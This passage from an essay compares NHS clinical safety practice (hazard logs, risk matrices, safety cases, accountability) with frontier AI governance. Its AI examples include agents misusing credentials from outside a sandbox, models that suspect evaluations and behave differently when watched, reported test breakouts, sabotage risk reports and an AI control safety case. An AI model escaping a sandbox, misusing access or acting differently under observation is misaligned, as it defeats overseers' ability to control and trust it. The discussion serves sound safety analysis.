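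A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for more safeguards. It can show when a model might be able to steal secrets, but not that the company's security team would lose a dispute with the head of research. Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to thresholds and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same problems.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a hypothetical frontier developer, which they constructed from public documents. Because failure mode analysis deals with the failures of individual components, they used STPA and two related methods instead. With one of these, they treated the published safety frameworks as a plan of who controls what and looked for gaps. They found that several duties had no named holder, including incident reporting and the assessment of catastrophic risk, even though the law already requires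 such assessments.

Applying STPA to the command to stop an agent showed that the command could come too late because approval was slow or a warning was stuck in a queue. The third method deals with safeguards that weaken through ordinary work. For example, permission exceptions pile up, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the amount of AI-written code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. A new model may arrive overnight while monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Reviewers may also read the agent's own explanation first and check the code against it, instead of judging the code independently.

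None of this proves that any real company has these problems. A company may have an internal owner it has never named publicly, and Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and expect that other analysts would produce a different list, as the two groups at the warfarin service did. The third method also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it would be a poor guide to a model that deliberately worked around its safeguards.

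*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) provides a table for classifying ways to lose control of an AI system. It has columns for the stage in the system's life, the hazard, the control action, the loss scenario, the causes and the features of AI behind them. These columns resemble the first half of an NHS hazard log entry, but the table has none for risk controls, owner or status, so it is better suited to describing hazards than managing them.

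*A Behavioural Framework* breaks the risk of losing control into 13 measurable aspects and compares 13 frontier models. The risk varied between models in ways that differences in capability alone could not explain. If this finding holds up, two models on the same side of a capability threshold could need quite different entries in the hazard log.

### Choosing what an AI hazard log should cover

An AI hazard log could cover a single use, a model release, a capability or the whole company. A log for each use is the closest to DCB0160. For example, an insurer that uses a model to answer customers' questions can describe its customers and staff, and work out who a wrong answer might harm. Deployers are the right people to keep these logs, because the developer cannot keep one for every use they invent. However, deployers' logs would not cover the developer's own internal use of the model.

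A hazard log for each release would fit alongside the system card. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that what an AI system can do increasingly depends on the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. The same model does better on many tasks with more computation. A release log could therefore go out of date without a new release. The developer would also have to copy a lasting problem, such as a slow shutdown procedure, from each log to the next, and copying hazards has already caused problems in the NHS.

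Frontier safety frameworks are already largely organised by capability, which keeps attention on a few severe dangers. But in NHS terms, a capability is usually a cause rather than a hazard. A model's knowledge of biology causes harm only if a safeguard fails and somebody acts on what they learn. Organising the hazard log by capability would also scatter the causes that several dangers share. For example, late alerts could worsen a cyberattack or a loss of control, but might not have an entry under either.

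Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier regulation to apply to large developers as companies, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. They argue that some risks come from activities that have little to do with a model's properties, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. They are discussing whom the law should cover, but the same reasoning favours one hazard log for the whole company. A slow shutdown procedure would then have a single entry, however many models it affected. Such a log could become too vague, since an entry for "misuse of AI" would be no more useful than one for "wrong prescription".

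It would probably be best for the company to keep a log in which each entry describes a specific harm and lists the releases and capabilities involved, while deployers keep logs for their own uses. One entry might describe a coding agent making a harmful change to the company's systems before anyone can stop it. It would list slow approvals, late alerts and monitoring tuned to an older model as causes, and human review of code as an existing control. The entry's owner should have the power to restrict the agent's use. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand a model's use inside the company, but none that could reduce it.

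## Scoring risks, testing controls and writing the safety case

The team rates a hazard from 1 to 5 by looking up its severity and likelihood scores in a matrix. Organisations can choose their own matrix. The one below comes from the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers the NHS's technical specification for exchanging patient records.

| Likelihood of harm | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
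|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (almost certain) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (expected in most cases) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (possible) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (will not happen in the great majority of cases) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (negligible or nearly so) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Severity depends on both the injury and the number of patients harmed. One death, or one permanent and life-changing disability, is major, while several are catastrophic. A severe injury to one patient is considerable if the patient should soon recover. Small injuries and brief upsets to one person are minor.

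The rating determines what the organisation has to do next.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The risk is unacceptable. |
| 4 | The organisation must remove the hazard or add controls until the risk is acceptable. |
| 3 | The risk is undesirable. The organisation should try to reduce it, and may accept it only if further reduction is impractical. |
| 2 | The risk is acceptable if reducing it further would cost more than it was worth. |
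| 1 | The risk is acceptable and needs no further action. |

The NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which covers referrals from the urgent care phone line, uses the same scales but also lets a team accept a score of 2 when reducing the risk further is impractical.

### An allergy missing from a clinic letter

Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft the letters its consultants send to GPs. A draft leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, the consultant signs it without noticing, and the GP prescribes penicillin. The patient could die, so the team scores the severity as major. It considers the harm possible, which counts as medium likelihood, and the two scores together give a risk rating of 3.

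The hospital then tells consultants to check allergies before they sign. The team expects this to prevent most of the errors, so it lowers the likelihood from medium to low. The rating is still 3, because medium and low likelihood both score 3 in the major column. It would fall to 2 only if the team scored the likelihood as very low.

Anyone who read only the ratings would conclude that the new check had achieved nothing. The team also has a reason to score the likelihood as very low without good evidence, since nothing else will change the rating. *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) reports that some teams start with a rating in mind and then look for scores to fit it.

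The hospital may accept a risk rated 3 only if reducing it further is impractical. The software could copy the allergy list straight from the patient's record instead of leaving the AI model to write it. That would probably be easy, so the hospital could not justify only telling consultants to be careful.

The rating also depends on what the team is counting. Here is the same hazard with some invented numbers:

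- The hospital sends 200,000 of these letters a year, of which 20,000 are about patients with a drug allergy.
- The software omits the allergy from 1% of those, or 200 letters.
- Consultants catch 80% of the omissions, so 40 letters go out without the allergy.
- In one case in 20, the GP relies on the letter and prescribes the drug, which happens to two patients a year.
- One in 20 of those patients has a life-threatening reaction, or one patient every ten years.

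The chance of serious harm from any single letter is one in two million, which is negligible, so the rating is 2. Over a year at this hospital the chance is about one in ten, which is low, so the rating is 3. A manufacturer with 100 such hospitals as customers should expect about ten life-threatening reactions a year, so harm is almost certain and the rating is 5. All three ratings are correct, but a team cannot tell from the scale which to use. A participant in Habli and colleagues' workshops said there was "no denominator for likelihood in most cases".

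A team can easily score the wrong event. In the same example, the software omits 200 allergies a year but seriously harms one patient every ten years, so omissions are 2,000 times as frequent as serious harm. The standards define likelihood as the likelihood of harm, but Habli and colleagues found that teams often scored the likelihood of the hazard instead and so overestimated the risk. For example, a late electronic prescription might be fairly common but seldom hurt anyone because the ward has a paper backup.

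### The case against risk matrices

The matrix gives the same rating to some very different risks. A near-certain inconvenience to one patient is rated 3, and so is a negligible chance that several patients will die. Seven of the 25 cells contain a 3, and people at the workshops complained that the middle of the matrix was too wide to be useful. The matrix also rates hazards one at a time. A system with 40 hazards rated 2 may well be more dangerous than a system with a single hazard rated 3, but the matrix has no way to add them up.

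Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such problems are general. A matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When the most severe harms are also the rarest, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Frontier safety frameworks are mostly about severe and rare harms.

Some of the analysts at the workshops replied that a matrix is for comparing risks, so it does not need to be precise. This is a reasonable defence of using words instead of numbers when there is little data, but it does not answer Cox, because he found errors in the comparisons themselves. A better defence is that the matrix gives clinicians and engineers a common language and makes them discuss severity and likelihood separately. A common language requires everyone to use the same matrix, but many participants thought each organisation should adapt it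 to its own circumstances. As a result, a manufacturer, a hospital and NHS Digital could each rate the same hazard differently.

Before-and-after ratings are also hard to compare. NHS England's hazard log template has an "initial" risk, which takes account of existing controls, and a residual risk, which takes account of additional ones. Safehand points out that the guidance defines existing controls as those currently in place. Read literally, this means the decision to go live depends on a residual risk calculated using controls that nobody has put in place yet. Once the hospital adds them, they become existing controls and lower the initial risk instead. Safehand itself treats ordinary professional practice as existing and everything the project adds as additional. In the letter example, one hospital might count the consultant's usual read-through as an existing control while another counted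 it as a new one, so their logs would show different amounts of improvement from identical software.

A matrix is still useful for sorting a long list of hazards quickly. For serious hazards, the log should also record what the team counted, over what period, and how it arrived at the scores.

### A model that uses credentials it was not given

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a routine software task, and the agent comes across somebody else's login details and uses them. It could then read, change or delete things it has no permission to touch.

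The NHS severity scale covers only injury and distress to patients, so the company would need a scale for other kinds of loss, such as a long outage or the theft of private data. Suppose it has one and rates the worst plausible outcome as equivalent to the NHS's "major".

To score likelihood, the company might look at Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

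If the company matched these percentages to the NHS scale, 39% would be medium and 3.1% would be low. Both are rated 3 in the major column, so the rating would not change even though the percentage fell by more than nine tenths.

But the company should not match its test rates to the likelihood scale, because they don't measure how often the model would misuse credentials in real use. The testers deliberately chose scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. The 3.1% is an estimate of how often it does so when it has the chance, and doesn't show how often real work would provide one. If one real task in 10,000 provided a chance, and the model behaved as it had in the tests, it would misuse credentials about three times in every million tasks. If one task in 100 did, it would do so about 310 times. The company would then have to estimate how many of those cases cause harm, just as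 the hospital had to distinguish omitted allergies from injured patients.

A developer could estimate the missing number by searching a sample of its own usage records for tasks in which the model could have accessed stray credentials. That would probably improve the estimate more than running the same test on another thousand scenarios.

The test rate is also less reliable if the model suspects that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that one model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and never misuses credentials in those, but misuses them in 31% of the rest. A second model misuses credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, whether or not it suspects a test. Both have an overall test rate of 3.1%, but if neither suspects a test in real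 use, the first will misuse credentials ten times as often there. A suspicion rate as high as 90% is plausible. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in a different set of tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse, because it may take more risks when it thinks nothing is at stake than it would in ordinary work. In several incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems during tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. So the company cannot even treat 3.1% as a minimum.

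Comparing models on the same test avoids some of these problems. The fall from 39% is good evidence that something improved, though it would be better evidence if both models had been equally suspicious. The log entry should therefore include the test rate, the test conditions, how often the model seemed suspicious, and a range for the likelihood instead of a single word.

### Checking that controls work

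The standards require organisations to verify their controls, which in practice means checking both that a control is in place and that it works. For example, a hospital might find that its new allergy check is switched on in every clinic but fails to recognise allergies that staff typed as free text.

Having consultants read the letters is a weak control for this hazard. A clinician at one of the workshops said that staff easily notice obviously wrong results, but that it is "harder in cases where the results are wrong but plausible". A letter that omits an allergy looks like a letter about a patient who has none. Habli and colleagues say that a team should rely on clinicians' vigilance only where clinicians could reasonably be expected to notice the fault, given their workload.

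The hospital could test an automatic check by removing the allergies from 300 old letters and counting how many of the omissions it catches. If it catches all 300, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the check misses no more than 1% of similar omissions. Lowering that 1% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 letters, again with every omission caught. The test letters must resemble the real ones. The hospital could not test its consultants in the same way if they knew about the test, because they would read more carefully than usual.

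Hospitals seldom have evidence this good. Workshop participants considered redesign the best kind of control and training a weak one, yet the most common controls were training and appeals to clinical expertise. Some safety cases named a "business process" as the control without describing it. Staff also invented workarounds after a system went live, often for good reasons, but hospitals rarely recorded or assessed these workarounds.

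*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) examines the kinds of control clinical teams choose, using 42 controls that teams at four NHS hospitals had planned after a systematic search for hazards. Two of the researchers independently sorted the controls using the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health's hierarchy, which ranks controls by expected effectiveness. They agreed on 86% and settled the rest by discussion.

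Thirty-five of the 42 controls were administrative, a type near the bottom of the hierarchy. They included new ward routines, clearer job responsibilities and a trolley that kept the equipment for treating sepsis in one place. Only three of these 35 were training. Six of the 42 were engineering controls, such as prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. The remaining control was a substitution, which replaced three types of pump for preventing blood clots with one standard device.

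Liberati and colleagues argue that the hierarchy treats training as a single thing, although it can mean anything from a lecture to a realistic simulation, and that it ignores whether a control suits the hazard. If staff make mistakes because they do not know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment. The study does not conclude that the 35 were bad choices, but it did not measure whether any of the controls worked, so it cannot settle the argument. The objection still makes verification more important, because a team that cannot judge a control by its category has to test it.

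One practical reason to prefer engineering controls for an AI agent is that they are easier to test than training. If the company removes other people's credentials, or blocks access to the systems they unlock, its security staff can attack those barriers themselves. Training the model not to use the credentials is harder to check, because the model may recognise the tests. A very capable model might still find a way through the barriers that the staff had missed, so the company would want both kinds of control.

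### Weighing the risk against the benefit

If a team has done everything practicable and the risk is still above the limit it set, the standards allow a risk-benefit analysis of whether the clinical benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Habli and colleagues give the example of moving from an old system to a new one. The changeover may put many patients at risk at once, but the hospital may decide that the new system is worth the risk.

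The benefits of the AI letters might be that consultants have more time for patients and GPs hear from them sooner. People leave allergies out of letters too. If the hospital has never counted the omissions in its existing letters, it cannot tell whether the AI makes patients less safe.

Other British industries have a stricter test, which comes from a 1949 court case about a coal miner's death. An operator must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The NHS rating of 2 is more lenient because the organisation can stop as soon as the cost exceeds the benefit. Habli and colleagues report that the stricter principle came up in the NHS safety cases but few teams applied it, and that the comparisons of risk and benefit had no statistical basis.

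Even the stricter test is controversial. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) describes how British Rail was criticised for deciding, based on a cost-benefit analysis, not to install automatic train protection across its network. Critics object that such a decision accepts deaths the operator could have prevented. Their objection is strongest when the victims had nothing to do with the activity, like people living near a chemical plant.

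Frontier AI often fits that description. A patient bears the risk of an AI-written letter but may also benefit from it, whereas the owner of a stolen login gets nothing from the agent's work. The clinical standards do not really cover a developer weighing its customers' gains against other people's losses.

### What the safety case report adds

NHS Digital's 2018 safety case report on the Healthy Child Record Standard has a typical structure. It begins with the purpose and scope, then describes how the team identified, evaluated and controlled the hazards, and ends with a summary safety statement and the approvals.

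*Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) compares a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper. The hazard log contains the results, and the safety case should explain what they mean and how far to trust them. PRSB's *Core Information Standard* includes a table that lists the requirements of DCB0129, each with a "Y" for compliant and a reference to a section of the report. From the table alone, a reader can quickly confirm that the team did each task, but cannot tell whether it did them well.

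Most NHS safety cases leave their argument implicit, but Habli and colleagues set it out. The main claim is that the system is safe to use in a defined setting. To support this, the team claims to have dealt with the risk from every identified hazard. For each hazard, the team must then show that the remaining risk is within the limit or that the clinical benefits outweigh it.

The word "identified" is an obvious weak point in this argument. The warfarin study suggested that even a careful team may miss a large share of the hazards, and a safety case can be logically sound but rest on an incomplete list. A good report should therefore explain how the team looked for hazards, who took part and why they stopped looking.

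These reports are rarely public. But Concentric, which makes software for recording patients' consent to treatment, publishes its safety case report and gives hospitals a template for adding their own. Habli and colleagues call the lack of credible public examples a major deficit, because clinicians struggle to learn what a good safety case looks like without seeing one.

### How good safety cases are in practice

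The 2018 paper by Habli and colleagues is still the most detailed study of NHS software safety cases. It draws on the same workshops and 20 safety cases as their earlier work on hazards. Five of NHS Digital's own safety experts reviewed the safety cases.

The researchers found that teams followed a systematic process and closely involved clinicians. But the descriptions of risks and controls were often as generic as those of the hazards, which made them hard to challenge. Organisations that had money for safety work typically used it to confirm that a system was acceptable, not to find out whether it was. The researchers blame the way people carried out the process, not the underlying argument. NHS Digital chose both the participants and the reports, and only one person reviewed each report, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

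*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines an attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, such as the recognition and treatment of sepsis in an emergency department. Nine hospital sites took part between 2011 and 2016, with training and expert support. The researchers conducted 143 interviews and analysed the 13 safety cases the teams produced.

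None of the 13 contained an unambiguous claim, backed by a strong argument, that the pathway was safe. The teams were much better at describing hazards than at showing that they had controlled them, and some listed what the project had done instead of explaining how safe the pathway now was. None explicitly discussed whether the team had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable.

Teams openly reported serious problems in these safety cases. One team listed 99 ways its pathway could fail and said that the pathway needed a radical redesign. Many of the hazards came from staffing levels or incompatible computer systems, which the clinical teams had no power to change. Some teams used their safety cases to tell senior leaders this and ask for help. The leaders did not always welcome it, and some worried that the best-documented hazard would get money that a worse one needed, or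 that a journalist would obtain the document. A frontier developer has more to lose than an NHS organisation from publishing a safety case with an unfavourable conclusion, so it has a stronger motive to prevent its staff from writing one.

The study covered pathways, which are harder to define than a piece of software, and no regulator was waiting for the results. It is therefore weak evidence of what the teams would have written if they had needed permission to operate.

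Regulated industries have had bad safety cases too. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, who found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers", was essentially a "paperwork" exercise and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Haddon-Cave condemned the Nimrod's safety case, which critics of safety cases often cite, but he also concluded that one prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. A regulator that requires a safety case may therefore achieve nothing if nobody competent tries to find fault with it.

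It is harder to say whether good safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues reviewed their use in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. For each industry, one expert carried out a rapid literature review and two others checked it. They found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted safety cases, often after a disaster, because it seemed sensible to write down the reasoning. Aircraft certification does not require safety cases, and flying is extremely safe.

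Safety cases may still be useful despite this lack of evidence. Sujan and Habli point out that safety cases are meant to prevent accidents so rare that researchers would struggle to measure any effect, and that safety cases vary too much to study as one thing. They think healthcare could produce better evidence because it has enough incidents for statistical analysis. Even so, nobody has evaluated the effect of the US Food and Drug Administration's 2010 guidance recommending safety cases for infusion pumps. For now, Sujan and Habli would prefer healthcare to use safety cases to improve its own services, not as a regulatory requirement.

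The NHS has also lacked an agreed way to distinguish a good safety case from a bad one. *What good looks like in clinical safety* (Oskrochi and Grimes, 2026) presents a tool for assessing the quality of safety cases under both DCB0129 and DCB0160. Such a tool is useful only if different assessors give the same document similar scores. Showing that a high score means a safer system would be much harder, because researchers would have to compare scores with later incidents, which NHS staff under-report.

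### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI researchers have mostly started from the safety argument instead of the hazard log. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that, if it is able, control measures are strong enough to stop it. The third is that, if they are not, the model can be trusted not to try. The fourth, which depends on AI systems becoming credible advisers, is that those advisers judge the model to be safe.

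The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. A developer cannot credibly argue that a model is unable to misuse credentials when the developer's own tests show the model doing so. The developer then has to rely on control measures or on the model's character, and the evidence for character comes largely from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way round this. It argues that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company will not leak sensitive information. The evidence comes from a red team, a group of people who play the attacker by building models that try to steal data from a copy of the company's working environment. The developer measures how often its controls stop these models. Because the developer assumes the worst about the agent's intentions,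 it does not need to know how the agent would behave if it thought nobody was watching.

The argument depends on three claims. The red team must have drawn out the model's full ability to steal data. The controls must work at least as well in real use as in the test. And the developer must be cautious when it estimates the probability of a real leak from the test results. This third claim covers the step from a test rate to a likelihood, which an NHS team can skip by choosing a word from a list. However, the argument is a sketch for an imaginary company, and a real developer would find all three claims hard to prove.

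Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is closer to a finished safety case. It argued that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Like the NHS scores, these ratings are expressed in words, so readers need the reasoning behind them to know what they mean.

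In some ways this is better than normal NHS practice, because Anthropic published its argument and someone outside the company examined it. But a report on one broad danger can leave out the smaller hazards that an NHS log would list separately. The stray login, for example, might take up a paragraph in a sabotage report, although the people who could fix it work in the team that manages the company's passwords.

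## Accepting the remaining risk and making a named person answerable

Once the safety case is finished, top management decides whether to authorise the deployment and accept the residual risk on the organisation's behalf (DCB0160, requirement 2.2.2). The clinical safety officer who approves the report vouches only for the assessment.

An officer may approve an accurate report that describes a serious risk, and an executive may accept that risk because the old system is worse or the ward cannot wait. Someone who did both jobs would have a reason to understate the risk in the report to make the decision easier to defend.

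DCB0129 is looser. It requires a manufacturer's top management only to define levels of authorisation, and does not specify how senior the person who releases a product must be.

### How two trusts assign the decision

At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, the officer recommends whether to go live and tells top management about any hazard with an unacceptable risk. The trust promises not to give officers delivery targets that could conflict with this advice. It has assigned the role of top management to its chief clinical information officer and its deputy chief information officer.

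The chief clinical information officer also belongs to the small team that carries out the risk assessment. If the team has trouble doing its job, it takes the problem to the same two people. A separate group approves or rejects any safety case in which a high risk remains, which gives some protection against one executive approving a project without proper scrutiny.

Rotherham Doncaster and South Humber NHS Foundation Trust lets either the chief executive or the director of health informatics accept the risk. The director sits on the clinical risk team with two safety officers. The trust also copies the risks from each safety case into its corporate risk register and reports them to its quality committee, so people outside the digital department should at least hear about them.

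In both trusts, the person who accepts the risk may also be responsible for launching the software on time. A late launch would count against that person straight away, whereas a wrong dose six months later might look like a nurse's mistake. An executive from outside the digital department would have less reason to hurry, but would probably need more help to understand the safety case.

NHS Digital, the former national agency, gave its safety specialists more power. According to NHS Digital's *Making health tech safe for patients*, safety officers and engineers reviewed the agency's products at a weekly meeting, and no product could go live until this group granted it "Clinical Authority to Release". A frontier developer has enough staff to copy this, unlike a hospital with one part-time safety officer.

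### Limits that organisations set for themselves

The standards let each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys accepts low and moderate risks, and accepts a significant risk if staff can show that they have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. In exceptional cases it will accept a high or very high risk if the clinical benefits justify it. In principle, then, no rating automatically rules out a project, whereas on the five-point scale for exchanging patient records a rating of 5 is unacceptable.

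Some of this freedom is unavoidable. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, which covers a national standard for referring patients, lists 25 hazards, seven of which still have a rating of 3 after controls. That rating is acceptable only where reducing the risk further is impractical. Whether it is impractical depends on each hospital's software and staff, so two hospitals could reasonably reach different answers. But patients cannot easily find out what limit their hospital has set, or whether it has changed.

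Frontier developers have the same freedom, and some have used it to loosen their limits. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

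OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A hospital could not defend a dangerous prescribing system by pointing out that another hospital uses a worse one, because the worse system does not endanger the first hospital's patients. A rival's frontier AI model, however, could harm the same people as a developer's own model. Anthropic's argument is therefore a serious one, and it depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. A pause would achieve a lot if they slowed down too, but it might achieve little if they took Anthropic's customers and researchers instead.

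But every developer can reason this way. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can go ahead by arguing that its contribution is small compared with the other four's, and together they create a risk of about 5% that none of them would have accepted alone. Outsiders also can't rely much on a limit that a company can lift when its rivals press ahead.

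Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants to take the choice away from developers. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a US federal regulator set minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework and update them periodically. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety research justified it, but could not reduce the margin of safety. This would remove much of the competitive pressure between American companies, though not the pressure from developers abroad.

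### What happens to the people responsible in the NHS

There seems to be no public record of anyone sanctioning an NHS safety officer or executive for breaching DCB0129 or DCB0160, although organisations do breach these standards. In the 2025 survey by Oskrochi and colleagues, 16 of the 204 organisations that replied said that none of the software they used had been through the required assessment.

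Neither standard sets a penalty for an individual. The legal duty behind them is weak because NHS bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, although NHS England expects future versions to rest on stronger powers. When asked in Parliament about suppliers that do not comply with DCB0129, a health minister said the organisations buying their systems were responsible for assessing the risks. In the answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, the minister mentioned no consequence for the supplier or its staff.

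A patient could still sue, and Oskrochi and colleagues think claimants could use a missing safety case as evidence that an NHS organisation had been reckless. That might well worry a hospital's board, but the organisation would pay any damages, and the executive who authorised the system might have left by then.

The safety officer may be more exposed to professional penalties than the executive, even though the officer only advises on the decision the executive makes. Officers are registered clinicians, so a professional regulator could in principle investigate one who approved a safety case without reading it, and the officer could lose their career. Peate (2026), in *The regulation of managers*, notes that NHS managers have no dedicated regulatory framework like those for doctors and nurses, so many executives might face no professional penalty for a bad decision.

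The UK government plans to narrow this gap with a law that would allow the Health and Care Professions Council to bar senior NHS leaders, meaning board directors and their direct reports, from their posts. A deputy chief information officer, one of the two people who act as top management at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, could easily be too junior to be covered. Trusts may have to move the decision to accept clinical risk higher up if they want the law to cover the people who make it.

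### The Senior Managers regime in finance

British banks have had a much stricter system since 2016. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming they did not know what was happening or a committee had made the decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which now covers most of the financial industry.

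Regulators must approve a person before they take one of the most senior jobs. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which describes the parts of the business the person will answer for. The firm must update the statement when the job changes significantly. Banks and other large firms also keep a map of how all the statements fit together, so that a regulator can see whether there is an important activity that nobody answers for.

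If the firm breaks a rule, a regulator can act against a senior manager when it can show three things:

- The firm breached a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent or stop it.

Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. It changed the law in 2016, and the regulator must now prove that a manager did not take them.

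Suppose the test applied to a hospital that uses AI to draft its clinic letters. The hospital breaks a rule by failing to verify its controls, a letter omits a patient's penicillin allergy, and the patient dies. In one version, the executive had asked for evidence that the allergy check worked and delayed the launch until test results arrived, which were convincing but false. In another, the executive had signed the authorisation without asking anything. The harm is the same, but only the second executive would face much risk under the test. A third executive who also asked nothing, but whose careful staff happened to verify the controls, would face none because there was no breach.

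Regulators have rarely fined anyone for this kind of failure. The case most like a health IT project is that of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use them properly for weeks. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly. He had too readily accepted the supplier's assurances that it was prepared, much as a hospital might rely on a manufacturer's safety case.

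In an earlier and more famous case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns. The case had little to do with oversight because it concerned his own actions, which would probably have been misconduct even without a statement of responsibilities.

A small number of fines might mean that the regime deters bad management, or that regulators find bad management too hard to prove. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation supported the first explanation. The great majority of the firms it surveyed said that the regime had improved behaviour. But the Authority supervises these firms and enforces the regime, so they had good reason to answer favourably. There was also no comparable group of banks without the regime. The evaluation is decent evidence that senior managers took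 their duties more seriously, but it doesn't show that banks became safer as a result.

The regime also produces a lot of paperwork. In 2025 the government and the regulators proposed substantially cutting its administrative burden, while keeping the principle that senior managers answer for their own areas.

### How the regime treats AI

Financial regulators considered creating a separate senior responsibility for AI but decided against it, partly because most respondents were opposed. Instead, the manager who already answers for an area of business also answers for the AI used there. Noon (2026), in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, gives the example of a bank's head of retail lending, who is accountable for any AI that helps decide who gets a loan and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to oversee it.

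This has an advantage over a single head of AI safety, because the head of lending can change how the bank lends or switch the software off. But the head of lending may know very little about AI. Noon, who advises boards on AI, says many organisations have an AI policy but nobody who could say, without checking, who is accountable for a particular system. He recommends a risk register with a named owner for each entry, which is close to an NHS hazard log with its owner field filled in. In his view, a brief AI update at the end of a routine meeting, with no real discussion in the minutes, is not evidence of oversight.

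At a frontier developer, the equivalent of the head of lending would be the head of research or the head of product. Suppose the head of research lets a coding agent change the company's systems, and the agent does serious damage before anyone can stop it. An investigator would ask whether the head of research had seen staff stop the agent in a drill, how long that took, and what was done about the delay. The investigator could answer these questions even if nobody understood exactly why the agent behaved as it did.

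But "reasonable" is harder to define for AI. A bank regulator can compare a manager with hundreds of others who have done the same job. Only a few people have run research at a frontier developer, and if all of them accept a dangerous practice, it could start to look reasonable. Someone outside the companies would have to define reasonable steps before the test could be of much use.

### What AI laws and proposals require

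California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 (2025) requires the framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it is carried out, but does not require the company to name an officer. The company is liable for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. A safety officer who went to the authorities would therefore have some protection, which NHS safety officers do not get from their own standards.

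New York came closer to requiring a named person. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

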